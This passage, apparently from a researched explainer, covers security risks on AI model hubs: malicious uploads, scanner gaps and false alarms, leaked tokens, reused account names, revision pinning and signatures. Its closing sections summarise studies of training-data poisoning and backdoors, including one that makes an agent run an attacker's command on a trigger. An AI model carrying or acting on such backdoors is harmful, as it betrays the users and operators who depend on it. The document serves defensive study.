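*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Malspark scanned 3,273,389 repositories, of which 226,310 had GGUF files. Five of those 226,310 were malicious, an estimated rate of 1 in 45,262.

Dividing by all public repositories gives a misleadingly low rate of about 1 in 655,000. Malspark looked for harmful instructions in chat templates and for programs hidden in GGUF files. It examined 572,184 templates, so most repositories had neither a chat template nor a GGUF file for it to check.

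In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) tested 105,000 Hugging Face models from 25 March to 5 May 2026. They loaded and ran each model on an isolated machine and recorded its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file, starting a program or connecting to another computer. Their tool, ModelShield, compares these records with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. They then kept ModelShield running until 19 August. They also cite a 2024 study by Zhao, Hou and colleagues, who searched for suspicious code in model files and dataset scripts.

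| Search | Models or repositories examined | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | More than 705,000 | 91 | About 1 in 7,700 |
| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,561 |
| Ali and Case, to August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 1 in 2,135 |
| Malspark, 26 November 2026 | 226,310 with GGUF files | 5 | 1 in 45,262 |

The rates differ about twentyfold, mostly because the meaning of "malicious" varies between rows. Ali and Case class only two of their first 41 models as real-world malware, one of them the fake Qwen2 from March. Many of the others started a program or opened a connection, which could be a demonstration as easily as an attack. Counting only the two gives a rate of 2 in 105,000, or 1 in 52,500, which is close to Malspark's. In the later period, Ali and Case found two more, or 1 in about 112,000.

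Researchers also test their defences on collections that include many demonstrations. Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files. When Ali and Case ran the same files, a third did no harm: one contained no payload, four broke before doing anything, and 23 did only something harmless, such as printing a line of text.

The five malicious repositories Malspark found are a lower bound on the total. Ali and Case's first 41 models were in pickle and related formats, and none was a GGUF file, so the two searches had different targets. Malspark also covered only public model repositories, not datasets or Spaces, and a scan can detect only the tricks its author thought of.

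Malspark's scan also came too late to count some malicious uploads. Hugging Face had disabled the AI agent's repositories two days earlier, and the fake privacy filter had been gone for six months. A count taken on a single day misses nearly all short-lived uploads. If a malicious repository typically lasts five days, then finding five on any given day would mean about 365 a year. This estimate is very rough, because only two accounts were behind the five repositories, but it shows that a low one-day count is compatible with a steady flow of attacks.

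### Downloads and victims

Malspark's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the article explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of people can't be higher than the number of downloads.

Ali and Case caught a fake model within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads. Most of these were probably automatic, since 126 people are unlikely to have found an unknown account's new model that quickly. Attackers can also inflate download counts themselves, as HiddenLayer suspects they did in May.

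Most people who downloaded these files were probably not infected. The infostealer worked only on Windows, and only after the user ran a script. The fake Qwen2 models from the autumn worked only with trust_remote_code enabled. People who downloaded Malspark's two Windows models before 26 November got the hidden program but not the template that would have prompted them to start it. Malspark's other three models could do harm only through an agent with permission to run commands, and only if the model followed the template.

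The count also leaves out copies elsewhere, such as the one on Ollama, and deleting a repository doesn't delete the file from anyone's disk.

Direct evidence of victims is scarce. The best comes from Pluto, which saw nine machines, apparently in one computing cluster, start mining cryptocurrency at the same moment and stop about six minutes later. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. So some machines were infected, but far fewer than 32,000 downloads might suggest.

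### How Hugging Face checks uploads

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, every file goes through ClamAV, a free antivirus program, each time the owner saves a change. Cisco, whose security team develops ClamAV, has updated it to recognise threats in AI model files. KIberblick, citing Hugging Face's documentation, reports that the malware scan covers only files under 2 GB. The repositories with GGUF files hold 2.56 petabytes in total, or about 11 GB each on average, so many of their files must be too big for the scan.

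A separate check handles pickle files. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the site shows users the functions that each file would import, so that they can judge for themselves. Picklescan compares these functions with lists of known ones, and the site labels the file as safe, caution or unsafe. The site also scans for secrets, meaning passwords and tokens that owners have left in their files by mistake.

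Outside companies provide further checks. JFrog's scanner reads any code in a model file and looks for harmful uses. According to Hugging Face's documentation page for the tool, *Third-party scanner*, its designers wanted fewer false alarms, since code in a model file is not always malicious. Protect AI's scanner covers pickle, Keras and other formats. Hugging Face also compares files with the malware database of VirusTotal, which Google owns. This covers more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories, according to Carreira and Quintero in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*.

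When a malware scan flags a file, the site warns users and advises the owner to remove it. But a file without a warning may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. Digregorio and colleagues found that Protect AI's scanner returned "No issue" for a format it did not support, when "not checked" would have been more accurate.

Gaps like these affect popular models too. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories from the year to June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of the 9,544 pickle-based model files it found, 685 (about 7%) had no valid result from Hugging Face's pickle scan.

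### Why lists of forbidden calls fall short

Most pickle scanners read a file without running it and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. This is fast and safe, but nobody has listed every dangerous function. Python and its add-on libraries contain a huge number of functions that can start a program or open a connection, often as a side effect of some ordinary task, and new library versions add more.

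The other problem is that the same function can be harmless in one file and harmful in another. ModelScan, a free scanner from Protect AI, has a list of forbidden functions that includes a common Python function for looking up part of an object. Ordinary models often use this function, so ModelScan flags them. Removing it from the list would let through any attack that relied on it. To tell harmless uses from harmful ones, a scanner has to work out what the file does with the function.

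Ali and Case's tests show how much a scanner's score depends on the files it is tested on. They ran the same tools on Kellas and colleagues' older collection and on the 41 malicious models they had found on Hugging Face themselves.

| Scanner | Caught in the older collection (of 84) | False alarms (of 252 harmless files) | Caught among the new finds (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
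| Picklescan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

Picklescan caught 94% of the older files but only 56% of the new ones. ModelScan's detection rate fell from 89% to 29%. The older collection came largely from files that scanners had already flagged, so high scores on it are unsurprising. Fickling's odd results come from its trouble with PyTorch's packaging, which was common in the older collection.

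ModelShield's perfect score in the last column means little, because the 41 malicious models are the ones it found. Ali and Case therefore ran all the list-based scanners on a group of 10,000 models and checked every flag by hand. They confirmed eight malicious models, and ModelShield had caught five of them. If it missed the same share elsewhere, there would be about 66 malicious models rather than 41, plus any that every scanner missed.

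*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports deliberate evasion attacks that got past ten scanners, four model hubs and PyTorch's weights-only loading.

### The cost of false alarms

Together, the scanners raised 565 flags on those 10,000 models, of which eight were real cases and 557 were false alarms. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take about 94 hours, or nearly 12 hours for every malicious model. Hugging Face gained roughly a million models in the past year, which would produce more than 56,000 flags at the same rate.

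In Qin and colleagues' survey, 8,859 files had a valid pickle result. Hugging Face showed users a "safe" label for 5,840 of them, "caution" for 2,998 (about a third) and "unsafe" for 21. The researchers judged all 21 files labelled "unsafe" to be harmless. In their tests, Picklescan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25%).

People who load dozens of harmless models that were flagged as risky will learn to click past the warnings. False alarms also push scanner developers to be more lenient, which makes sense when nearly every flag is wrong but can let real attacks through.

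Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, is designed to avoid this trade-off. It follows a pickle file's instructions step by step without carrying out the risky ones, then classifies each suspicious function by how the file uses it. On a test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it caught every malicious model, with a false alarm rate of 0.7%. That is a large improvement, though the same team built both the scanner and the test set. Even at that rate, scanning the 9,544 pickle files in their survey would produce about 67 false alarms.

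ModelShield raised no false alarms in the older collection because it reports only harmful behaviour that occurs during its test. It therefore misses attacks that don't run then, such as those that wait for a certain date or work only on Windows. Malspark's five models would probably have passed, since loading them does nothing unusual.

ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds to scan a model, and Ali and Case estimate that one copy can process about 4,856 models a day. A million new models a year is about 2,700 a day, so a few machines could keep up with new uploads, though not necessarily with every later change to them. ModelShield cannot currently scan files over 5 GB. Ali and Case recommend using it alongside list-based scanners, which can catch code that never runs during a test.

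### Rare, or undercounted?

Some of these findings are reassuring. Between 1 in 112,000 and 1 in 45,000 of the models that researchers examined in 2026 were real malware. Hugging Face usually acted within days of a report, and many of the other models labelled malicious did no harm. Some press accounts exaggerate. In May, The Next Web (2026) described the platform as "systematically compromised", with hundreds of malicious models. BriefGlance's *JFrog Report Reveals Surge in Software Supply Chain Attacks* gives JFrog's latest count as 495, which is only about 1 in 6,000 of the hub's three million models, and JFrog's 2024 count probably included many tests.

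Outside researchers found all five of the 2026 cases described above, and in at least four of them Hugging Face's scanners had missed something. Each new search method has also found models that earlier ones missed. The removal times look good partly because they cover only malicious uploads that somebody noticed.

So malicious uploads are probably rare and undercounted. Even if researchers have found only a tenth of the malware, the rate would still be between 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 11,000, and a model picked at random would almost certainly be safe. The claim that malicious uploads are removed quickly is weaker. The fake privacy filter reached the top of the trending list in less than a day, and the autumn's cryptominers came back within days of their removal.

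Laboratories don't pick models at random, however, so a laboratory's own choices probably predict its risk better than these averages do. A team that used only the official releases of large companies would have avoided every malicious model described here from 2026, because all of them came from unknown accounts or imitators. A team that studies abliterated models, or tries a stranger's conversion on the day it appears, takes a much larger risk. Using familiar accounts helps only while their owners control them, and JFrog suspects that attackers had hijacked some of the older accounts behind the game-cheat pages.

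## How can a trusted repository change without its users noticing?

Scripts that load a model usually name a repository without pinning a revision, so they get the newest version when they run. The files can change while the name stays the same for years, and whoever controls the name decides which files later users download.

Most changes are harmless. An owner corrects a test question or replaces a faulty chat template, and users get the correction without doing anything. A harmful change would reach them the same way. Two of the malicious models that Malspark found in November 2026 had harmless chat templates for the first few days, until the uploader replaced them. A user who had carefully read a template when it was first uploaded would have had no reason to check it again.

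The repository's history shows which files changed and when, but scripts don't read it. A person who did would learn little about a change to the weights, because the weights are numbers that people can't interpret by reading them.

The change also reaches different machines at different times. If one of a laboratory's servers last checked the hub in March and another in June, the laboratory could test different files on them and report both results under the same model name. This can spoil a comparison even when everyone involved is honest.

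An outsider can gain control of a trusted name by stealing its owner's access token or by registering the name after the owner gives it up. They can also take over a service whose changes the owner accepts without much thought.

### What a leaked token allows

Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three kinds of token. A read token can download anything its owner can, including private repositories. A write token can also change any repository its owner can change. A fine-grained token covers only the repositories and actions its owner selects.

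Write tokens are risky because they work on every repository their owner can edit. A researcher might create one to upload a small dataset, but if they also have permission to edit an organisation's popular models, the same token can change those too. Git accepts a token in place of a password, so a thief needs only the token to push a new revision, which appears under the trusted account's name.

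Tokens usually leak by accident. A programmer pastes one into a script to get it working and later publishes the script. Deleting the token from the latest version doesn't remove it from the Git history, so the owner also has to cancel it. Leaked tokens then end up in training datasets, because people who collect public code and web pages also collect any tokens in them.

Software can leak tokens even when the user is careful. Tenable's *Gradio* (2026) describes a flaw in a popular library for building web apps around models. Some apps that ran outside Hugging Face could expose their owner's Hugging Face token to visitors until version 6.6.0 fixed this. The security company Aikido (2026) found that versions 0.10.0 to 1.15.0 of Hugging Face's own download library often saved tokens in files that other users of the same computer could read. This matters little on a personal laptop, but many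 researchers share servers.

### From 1,681 tokens to 221,303 credentials

In November 2023, Lanyado, who worked for the security company Lasso, searched public files on GitHub and Hugging Face for anything that looked like a Hugging Face token (*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, 2023). Lanyado then checked which tokens still worked and what they permitted.

The 1,681 valid tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Tokens belonging to 655 users allowed changes, and 77 of these could change an organisation's repositories. Lanyado gained full access to the organisations behind three well-known families of language models: Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia. To demonstrate this access, Lanyado created a repository called "test" in Meta's Llama account. The tokens also gave write access to 14 datasets with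 tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month.

The 1,681 tokens include some that were read-only. The 77 matter most for the integrity of widely used models, and just one of them could have been enough to alter a model with millions of downloads. Lanyado reports no sign that anyone else had used the tokens first.

Lanyado warned the owners, and many of the large companies cancelled their tokens the same day. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* reports that Hugging Face invalidated the tokens he had found and was working with GitHub to stop people from publishing valid ones.

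The next leak came from Hugging Face itself, which disclosed unauthorised access to Spaces in May 2024. App owners store tokens and passwords there so that their apps can use other services, and the intruders may have obtained some of these secrets. SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack* reports that the company cancelled the Hugging Face tokens among them and notified the affected users. According to TechTarget, it was unclear how many users were affected. Even users who had never published a token could have had one stolen.

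GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, found that Hugging Face tokens leaked more than 130,000 times on public GitHub in 2025, about eighty times Lanyado's earlier count. But GitGuardian counted every leak, whether or not the token still worked, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether the problem has grown. If one in a hundred of those leaks was a separate working token, there would be about 1,300, slightly fewer than Lanyado found.

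Hugging Face's total was about the same as the year before, which is mildly encouraging given that leaks of keys for AI services in general rose by 81%. GitGuardian also found that code changes written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, contained secrets about twice as often as the average change on public GitHub. It attributes this to people repeating their bad habits faster when they produce code faster, rather than to the assistant in particular.

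Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports the largest search of this kind. It covered every public dataset on Hugging Face, or 187 million files, and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked. They were in 6,003 datasets, about 1% of the 500,000 on the platform. These credentials open many kinds of service, including databases and cloud storage, so most may have nothing to do with changing models. But they were publicly visible even though Hugging Face already scans uploads for secrets, as Digregorio and colleagues describe.

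Leaked secrets often aren't cancelled even after they are found. GitGuardian (2026) retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. That figure covers all kinds of service, so Hugging Face's rate could be higher or lower.

### What Hugging Face has changed

Hugging Face has responded mainly by limiting what each token can do and how long it lasts. After the Spaces incident, it removed tokens that belonged to whole organisations, strengthened protection for stored secrets and made fine-grained tokens the default. It also planned to retire the older read and write tokens, but its documentation still lists both as options.

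The changes of 2026 deal with automated publishing, in which programs upload models without a person present. These programs used to need a stored token, which anyone who broke into the system could copy. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, since 8 June a program can prove its identity through the service that runs it, such as GitHub, and receive a short-lived token. Since 12 June, companies on the Enterprise plan can also create accounts for programs, with access only to what each task needs. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) announced ready-made sets of permissions on 14 July, so users no longer have to choose each permission themselves.

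Another change makes leaked tokens easier to cancel. Anyone who finds a Hugging Face token, even without rights over the account, can submit it to the company, which disables it at once and emails the owner. GitGuardian lists this service among its scanner's functions, so a company that searches for leaked tokens can also have them disabled. In 2023 Lanyado had complained that the platform did not do enough about exposed tokens.

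Organisations on paid plans can require an administrator to approve fine-grained tokens and can refuse the older kinds. A small research group on a free account has to rely on each member to handle tokens carefully. One member's old write token, left in a forgotten script, could let an attacker alter everything the group has published. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) again advised users to replace their tokens.

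### Names that change hands

A stranger can sometimes take over an account's name without stealing anything. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after a Hugging Face account was deleted, someone else could register its name and publish a model at the old address. Any script that still used that address would then download the new owner's files.

Suppose a safety group publishes a classifier and later deletes its account. Scripts that depend on the classifier stop with an error, so at least some users notice. If a stranger then registers the account name, the scripts start working again, and the users may assume the original owner has returned.

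Users get less warning if the group first moves the classifier to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so old scripts keep working without updates. But if the group then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, any repository the stranger creates at the old address takes precedence over the redirect. Users never see an error, and the original classifier is still online at its new address.

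Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the model catalogues of two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, still listed some Hugging Face models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered abandoned account names and used them to publish models that gave the researchers access to the machine running the model. They removed the harmful parts after the tests.

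A customer of either service could therefore have received a stranger's model without visiting Hugging Face. Kaggle's catalogue also contained models with reusable names, and the researchers found thousands of GitHub projects, some well known, that referred to such models.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now checks daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks customers from deploying them. This protects Google's customers but not people who download directly from Hugging Face. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk still existed.

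The problem isn't new. In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, Garrett Calpouzos of the software company Sonatype calls it "repo-jacking by another name" and notes that some other platforms put a placeholder on risky names so that strangers can't take them. A hub could also permanently retire deleted names. An owner who deleted an account by mistake would then need help to reuse its name, which seems a small drawback by comparison.

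Look-alike organisations exploit a similar trust in names. They can fool people who want to download a model, as the fake privacy filter of May 2026 did, but also people who upload one. In one exercise, a researcher registered an organisation on Hugging Face under a real company's name. The company's employees assumed it was official, joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and alter.

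### The conversion service

In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* described a weakness in a Hugging Face service that converted models from PyTorch's pickle files to safetensors to make them safer. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, including someone else's. The service converted the weights, and an official account called SFconvertbot sent the owner a pull request, a proposed change the owner could accept or reject.

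Hugging Face's conversion service opened each pickle file without restrictions, so a malicious model could run code inside it. The service also held the official account's token, and someone who took the token could have proposed changes to any repository on the site in Hugging Face's name. An intruder could also have altered other people's models as the service converted them.

Owners still had to accept each proposal, but they had little reason to refuse. Each came from an official account and offered a safer file, and nobody can judge a set of weights by looking at it. HiddenLayer gives the example of a Google image model, downloaded more than 3.8 million times in a month, whose owners had accepted the bot's new weights but rejected someone else's change to the description. People can read a description and argue about it, so it may get more scrutiny than the weights, which determine how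 the model behaves.

HiddenLayer tested the method on its own copy of the service and partly on the real one, but did not take the token. By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions, all of which would need checking if someone had misused the service earlier. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had.

Hugging Face later fixed the weakness, as its published code shows. An earlier version of its conversion program loads pickle files without restrictions. The later version uses PyTorch's weights-only loading, which rejects the calls that made the attack possible. The program also compares each converted table of numbers with the original and stops if they differ.

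### How many projects pin their models?

Stolen tokens, reused names and bad conversions all do more damage when software accepts the latest version automatically. In *Silent Injection* (undated), Hinds and Kammel tried to measure how often software does this. They started with the 50,000 top open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's Transformers library. A program then searched their code for places that download a model, dataset or other file from Hugging Face.

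The study treats a download as safe only if the code gives the hash of one exact revision. It counts a version label such as "v1.0.0" as unsafe, though many programmers would expect one to be enough. A repository's owner can move the label to different files. The same applies to "main", the usual name for the current version.

| Rating | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,618 | 97.0% |
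| Partly safe | 48 | 2.9% |
| Safe | 2 | 0.1% |

Hinds and Kammel's headline claim that 99% of the projects have the weakness is right only if partly safe projects are counted as having it. The exact figure is then 99.9%, compared with 97% if they are not counted. The difference hardly matters in practice, since only two of the 1,668 projects were fully safe.

The study measures projects' exposure to attacks rather than how often attacks happen. An unpinned project is in danger only if somebody gains control of a repository it uses, and most of these projects probably download from large companies that protect their accounts fairly well. The figures also don't separate finished products from examples and tests, where an unexpected change would usually do less harm. Still, the result suggests that if an attacker altered a popular model, almost nothing in its users' code would stop them from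 downloading the new version.

None of the researchers who found these weaknesses reports catching anyone using them to alter a trusted model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a project that doesn't pin its models probably doesn't keep hashes of them either. So its owners would have trouble noticing a change even if they looked for one.

### What pinning, hashes and signatures prove

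Pinning is the easiest remedy, but each download needs its own pin. Hinds and Kammel's example of safe code pins the model to one hash and its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model, to another.

Pinning also protects against name reuse. If a stranger re-creates a deleted repository, the pinned revision won't be there, and the download will fail. The stranger could upload the original revision again, but the user would then get the original files.

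A user who pins a version still relies on the hub to send the right files. If intruders controlled the hub, they might send different files. To guard against that, the user has to check the files after they arrive.

Users can check whether a file has changed by using its hash. The publisher posts a hash of each file, and the user computes it again after downloading. If the two match, the file is identical to the one the publisher hashed.

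A hash printed in a paper or saved on a different site is much better than one stored next to the file, because an attacker would have to change the file and the hash in separate places. Laboratories can also record a file's hash when they first use it. This lets them detect any later change, though it doesn't show that the first copy was right.

**Signing** adds proof of who approved the files. The publisher uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature from the files' hashes. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can make a valid signature. Someone who stole the publisher's Hugging Face token could upload a different model but couldn't sign it as the publisher, as long as the private key was kept somewhere else.

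Users then need to know which public key belongs to which publisher. Sigstore, a free system that Hinds created before the pinning study, reduces this problem by tying signatures to an existing identity, such as an email account, and recording them in a public log. The model-signing project at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, applies the same idea to AI models. It lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the list, so one signature covers the whole folder.

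A signature protects only the people who check it. Pinning takes a few extra characters in a line of code, yet Hinds and Kammel found that almost nobody did it throughout a project. Verifying signatures would probably not be much more common unless the download software did it automatically.

The remedies protect against different events:

| Event | Pinned revision | File hash from a separate source | Publisher's signature |
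|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uploads new files with a stolen token | User keeps the old files | Reveals the change | Check fails, unless the thief also has the key |
| A stranger registers a deleted name | Download fails, or user gets the original files | Reveals any change | Check fails |
| The owner accepts a harmful proposal | User keeps the old files | Reveals the change | Check passes if the owner signs the result |
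| The owner deletes the repository | Download fails | No help | No help |
| The files were harmful from the start | No help | No help | No help |

A laboratory needs its own copy of a repository to keep using it after the original is deleted. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend private copies for sensitive work, and advise scanning the files before copying them. A private copy doesn't change when the hub's version does, but someone has to store it and keep track of where it came from.

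### Pinning in safety research

Safety researchers can already use the Inspect framework to load a particular revision of a Hugging Face dataset. Safety's *Inspect-ai*, a copy of the framework's release notes, shows that this option was added in version 0.3.48. The option accepts either a hash or the name of a branch such as "main", but only a hash fixes the contents.

Pinning a dataset to a revision better protects a researcher against changes but leaves them more exposed to an outage. When a test requests a revision, Inspect checks with Hugging Face every time and ignores the copy it saved earlier, according to the same notes. Keeping a separate copy of the data protects against both problems.

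The hash list that comes with *Who Judges the Judges?* also gives the number of records in each part of the dataset, so it can reveal a missing portion as well as an altered file. Its main weakness is that it is stored with the data, so an intruder could rewrite both. The researchers could easily fix this by printing the hash of the list in the paper. A rewritten list would then not match the hash in copies of the paper that thousands of people may already have saved.

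The SimpleAudit team could have used hashes in the same way. Without them, a reader who downloads one of the team's altered Qwen models next year can't be sure the file hasn't changed. With one hash per model file, the reader could check in a few minutes.

Pinning doesn't help with models that run on another company's computers. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) tested five guards, which are models that check text for harmful content before an application acts on it. Four ran locally, so a researcher could record which files were in use. The largest, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, ran through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting the models. Its weights are public, but OpenRouter's users can't inspect the copy that processes their requests.

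In that situation researchers can at least preserve what the model produced. Kanwat released the result files behind every number in the paper, so a later change to the service can't alter the evidence for the original findings. Kanwat also assigned each test item to training, development or final testing according to a hash of its text, so anyone with the same text and rule can reproduce the division without having to trust a separate list.

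Pinning blocks good changes along with bad ones, which is a drawback for any project that lasts more than a few months. If the owner of a test set corrects a wrong answer, a pinned test keeps using the wrong one. A reasonable practice is to keep the pin for the published result, then run the test again on the new revision and report both scores. This takes more work, but it shows how much of the difference comes from the data.

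Pinning a revision also doesn't help if that revision is already harmful. Someone who pinned the fake Qwen2 model in March 2026 would have got the same malware at every download until Hugging Face removed it. The choice of revision therefore matters, and waiting before adopting a new one can help. The fake Qwen2 was online for about five days and the fake privacy filter for even less, so a two-week delay would have avoided both. It might not have avoided the autumn's cryptominers, one of which stayed up for as long as two months. If the harm is in the weights themselves, two weeks may not be long enough for anyone to notice it.

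## Can a model or dataset be harmful when its files contain no malicious code?

Yes, because training can put bad behaviour into a model's weights. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes this learned behaviour from malicious code hidden in a model's files. File scanners look for code, so they can't detect bad behaviour stored in the weights, which are numbers.

Researchers worry most about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. An attacker can upload a model trained to have a backdoor, or poison data that others will use for training. A poisoned dataset contains only text or images, and each item may look harmless on its own.

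Almost everything known about these attacks comes from experiments in which researchers poisoned their own models.

### Datasets made of links

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than collections of image files. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion addresses, each with a caption. Copies of the images would fill several hundred terabytes and could raise copyright and privacy problems, so users download each image from the website that hosts it. Pinning the list to one revision keeps the addresses the same, but two laboratories with identical lists can still get different images if the websites changed between their downloads.

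Websites also change owners. When someone stops paying for a domain name, anyone else can register it and choose what appears at the old addresses. Reused account names on Hugging Face create the same problem, but a list of links depends on far more names. LAION-400M, an earlier list, depends on 5.6 million domain names.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated the cost of exploiting this in ten datasets. At 2023 prices, an attacker could often control at least 0.01% of a dataset's images for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, 0.01% is roughly 40,000.

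Far fewer images can be enough. The team replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. They tried to make the model misidentify one particular image and succeeded 60% of the time. They also tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, treat a chosen image as explicit, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the team bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and logged the requests sent to them. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have altered. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none. The one domain that fitted the pattern of an attack belonged to a speculator who had replaced its images with advertisements.

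After the team warned the maintainers, six of the datasets published hashes of their images. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets that appeared after the team first released its findings had no hashes.

Checking hashes also excludes harmlessly altered images, which may explain some of the reluctance to do it. Conceptual Captions 3M listed 3.3 million images in 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Websites often resize or recompress their images, which changes the hash. A user who required matching hashes would therefore lose two thirds of the dataset, mostly for harmless reasons.

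Text datasets usually include the text itself, which avoids this problem, but they can still capture a page while it is vandalized. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed vandal could get altered text into 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia, if Wikipedia's limits on mass editing didn't stop them. Editors would soon repair the live pages, but the snapshot would keep the vandalism. The team suggested delaying each snapshot by a day or so and applying the editors' corrections before release.

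### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would be an enormous amount of text for a large model, so large models seemed fairly safe. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

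The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They usually used 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models got more text. (A token here is a word or part of a word, not an access token.) They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times.

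The poisoned documents trained the models to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. This behaviour is harmless and easy to measure with perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger phrase means noticeably worse text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

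For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The model had more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this did not protect it. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two smaller experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

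People sometimes go well beyond the study's evidence by citing it as proof that 250 web pages can corrupt any AI system. Producing gibberish is much simpler than, say, writing code with a hidden flaw, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviours or larger models. The researchers also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

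*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which a model's sensitivity to poison depended on both its size and how far training had progressed. The figure of 250 is therefore best read as a result for one simple behaviour under one training schedule.

### Getting poison in, and making it last

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into a training set at all, rather than writing enough of it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard it is to get text in for someone who can only post comments on other people's websites. They simulated the comments on saved copies of web pages instead of posting real ones.

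About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a training set. An automated campaign could do that, but it would take much more work than writing 250 documents. Filters differ between developers, so the estimate applies only to pipelines like the one tested.

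In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more dangerous behaviour and tracked it through post-training. They trained models to act as agents that type commands into a computer, and the backdoor made an agent run a command the attacker chose. They poisoned only the pretraining text, the large body of text from which a model first learns language, and kept all later training data clean.

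The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned. The more effective of two triggers worked on 13.1% of test prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion. A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the single-attempt rate is lower. The other trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests.

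This attack needed far more text than the gibberish one. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the weaker trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. The researchers didn't try the stronger trigger with so few documents, so a few thousand might do more damage than this result suggests.

The two studies reached opposite results on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with model size. Graf and colleagues taught models to favour one company over another, and the larger models kept less of the effect after post-training. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40%, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. The studies planted very different behaviours in models of very different sizes. A rule tied to a trigger may survive because ordinary training rarely affects it,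 while a general preference competes with everything else the model learns. Neither team tested models close in size to the best current ones.

### PoisonGPT and the cases on hubs

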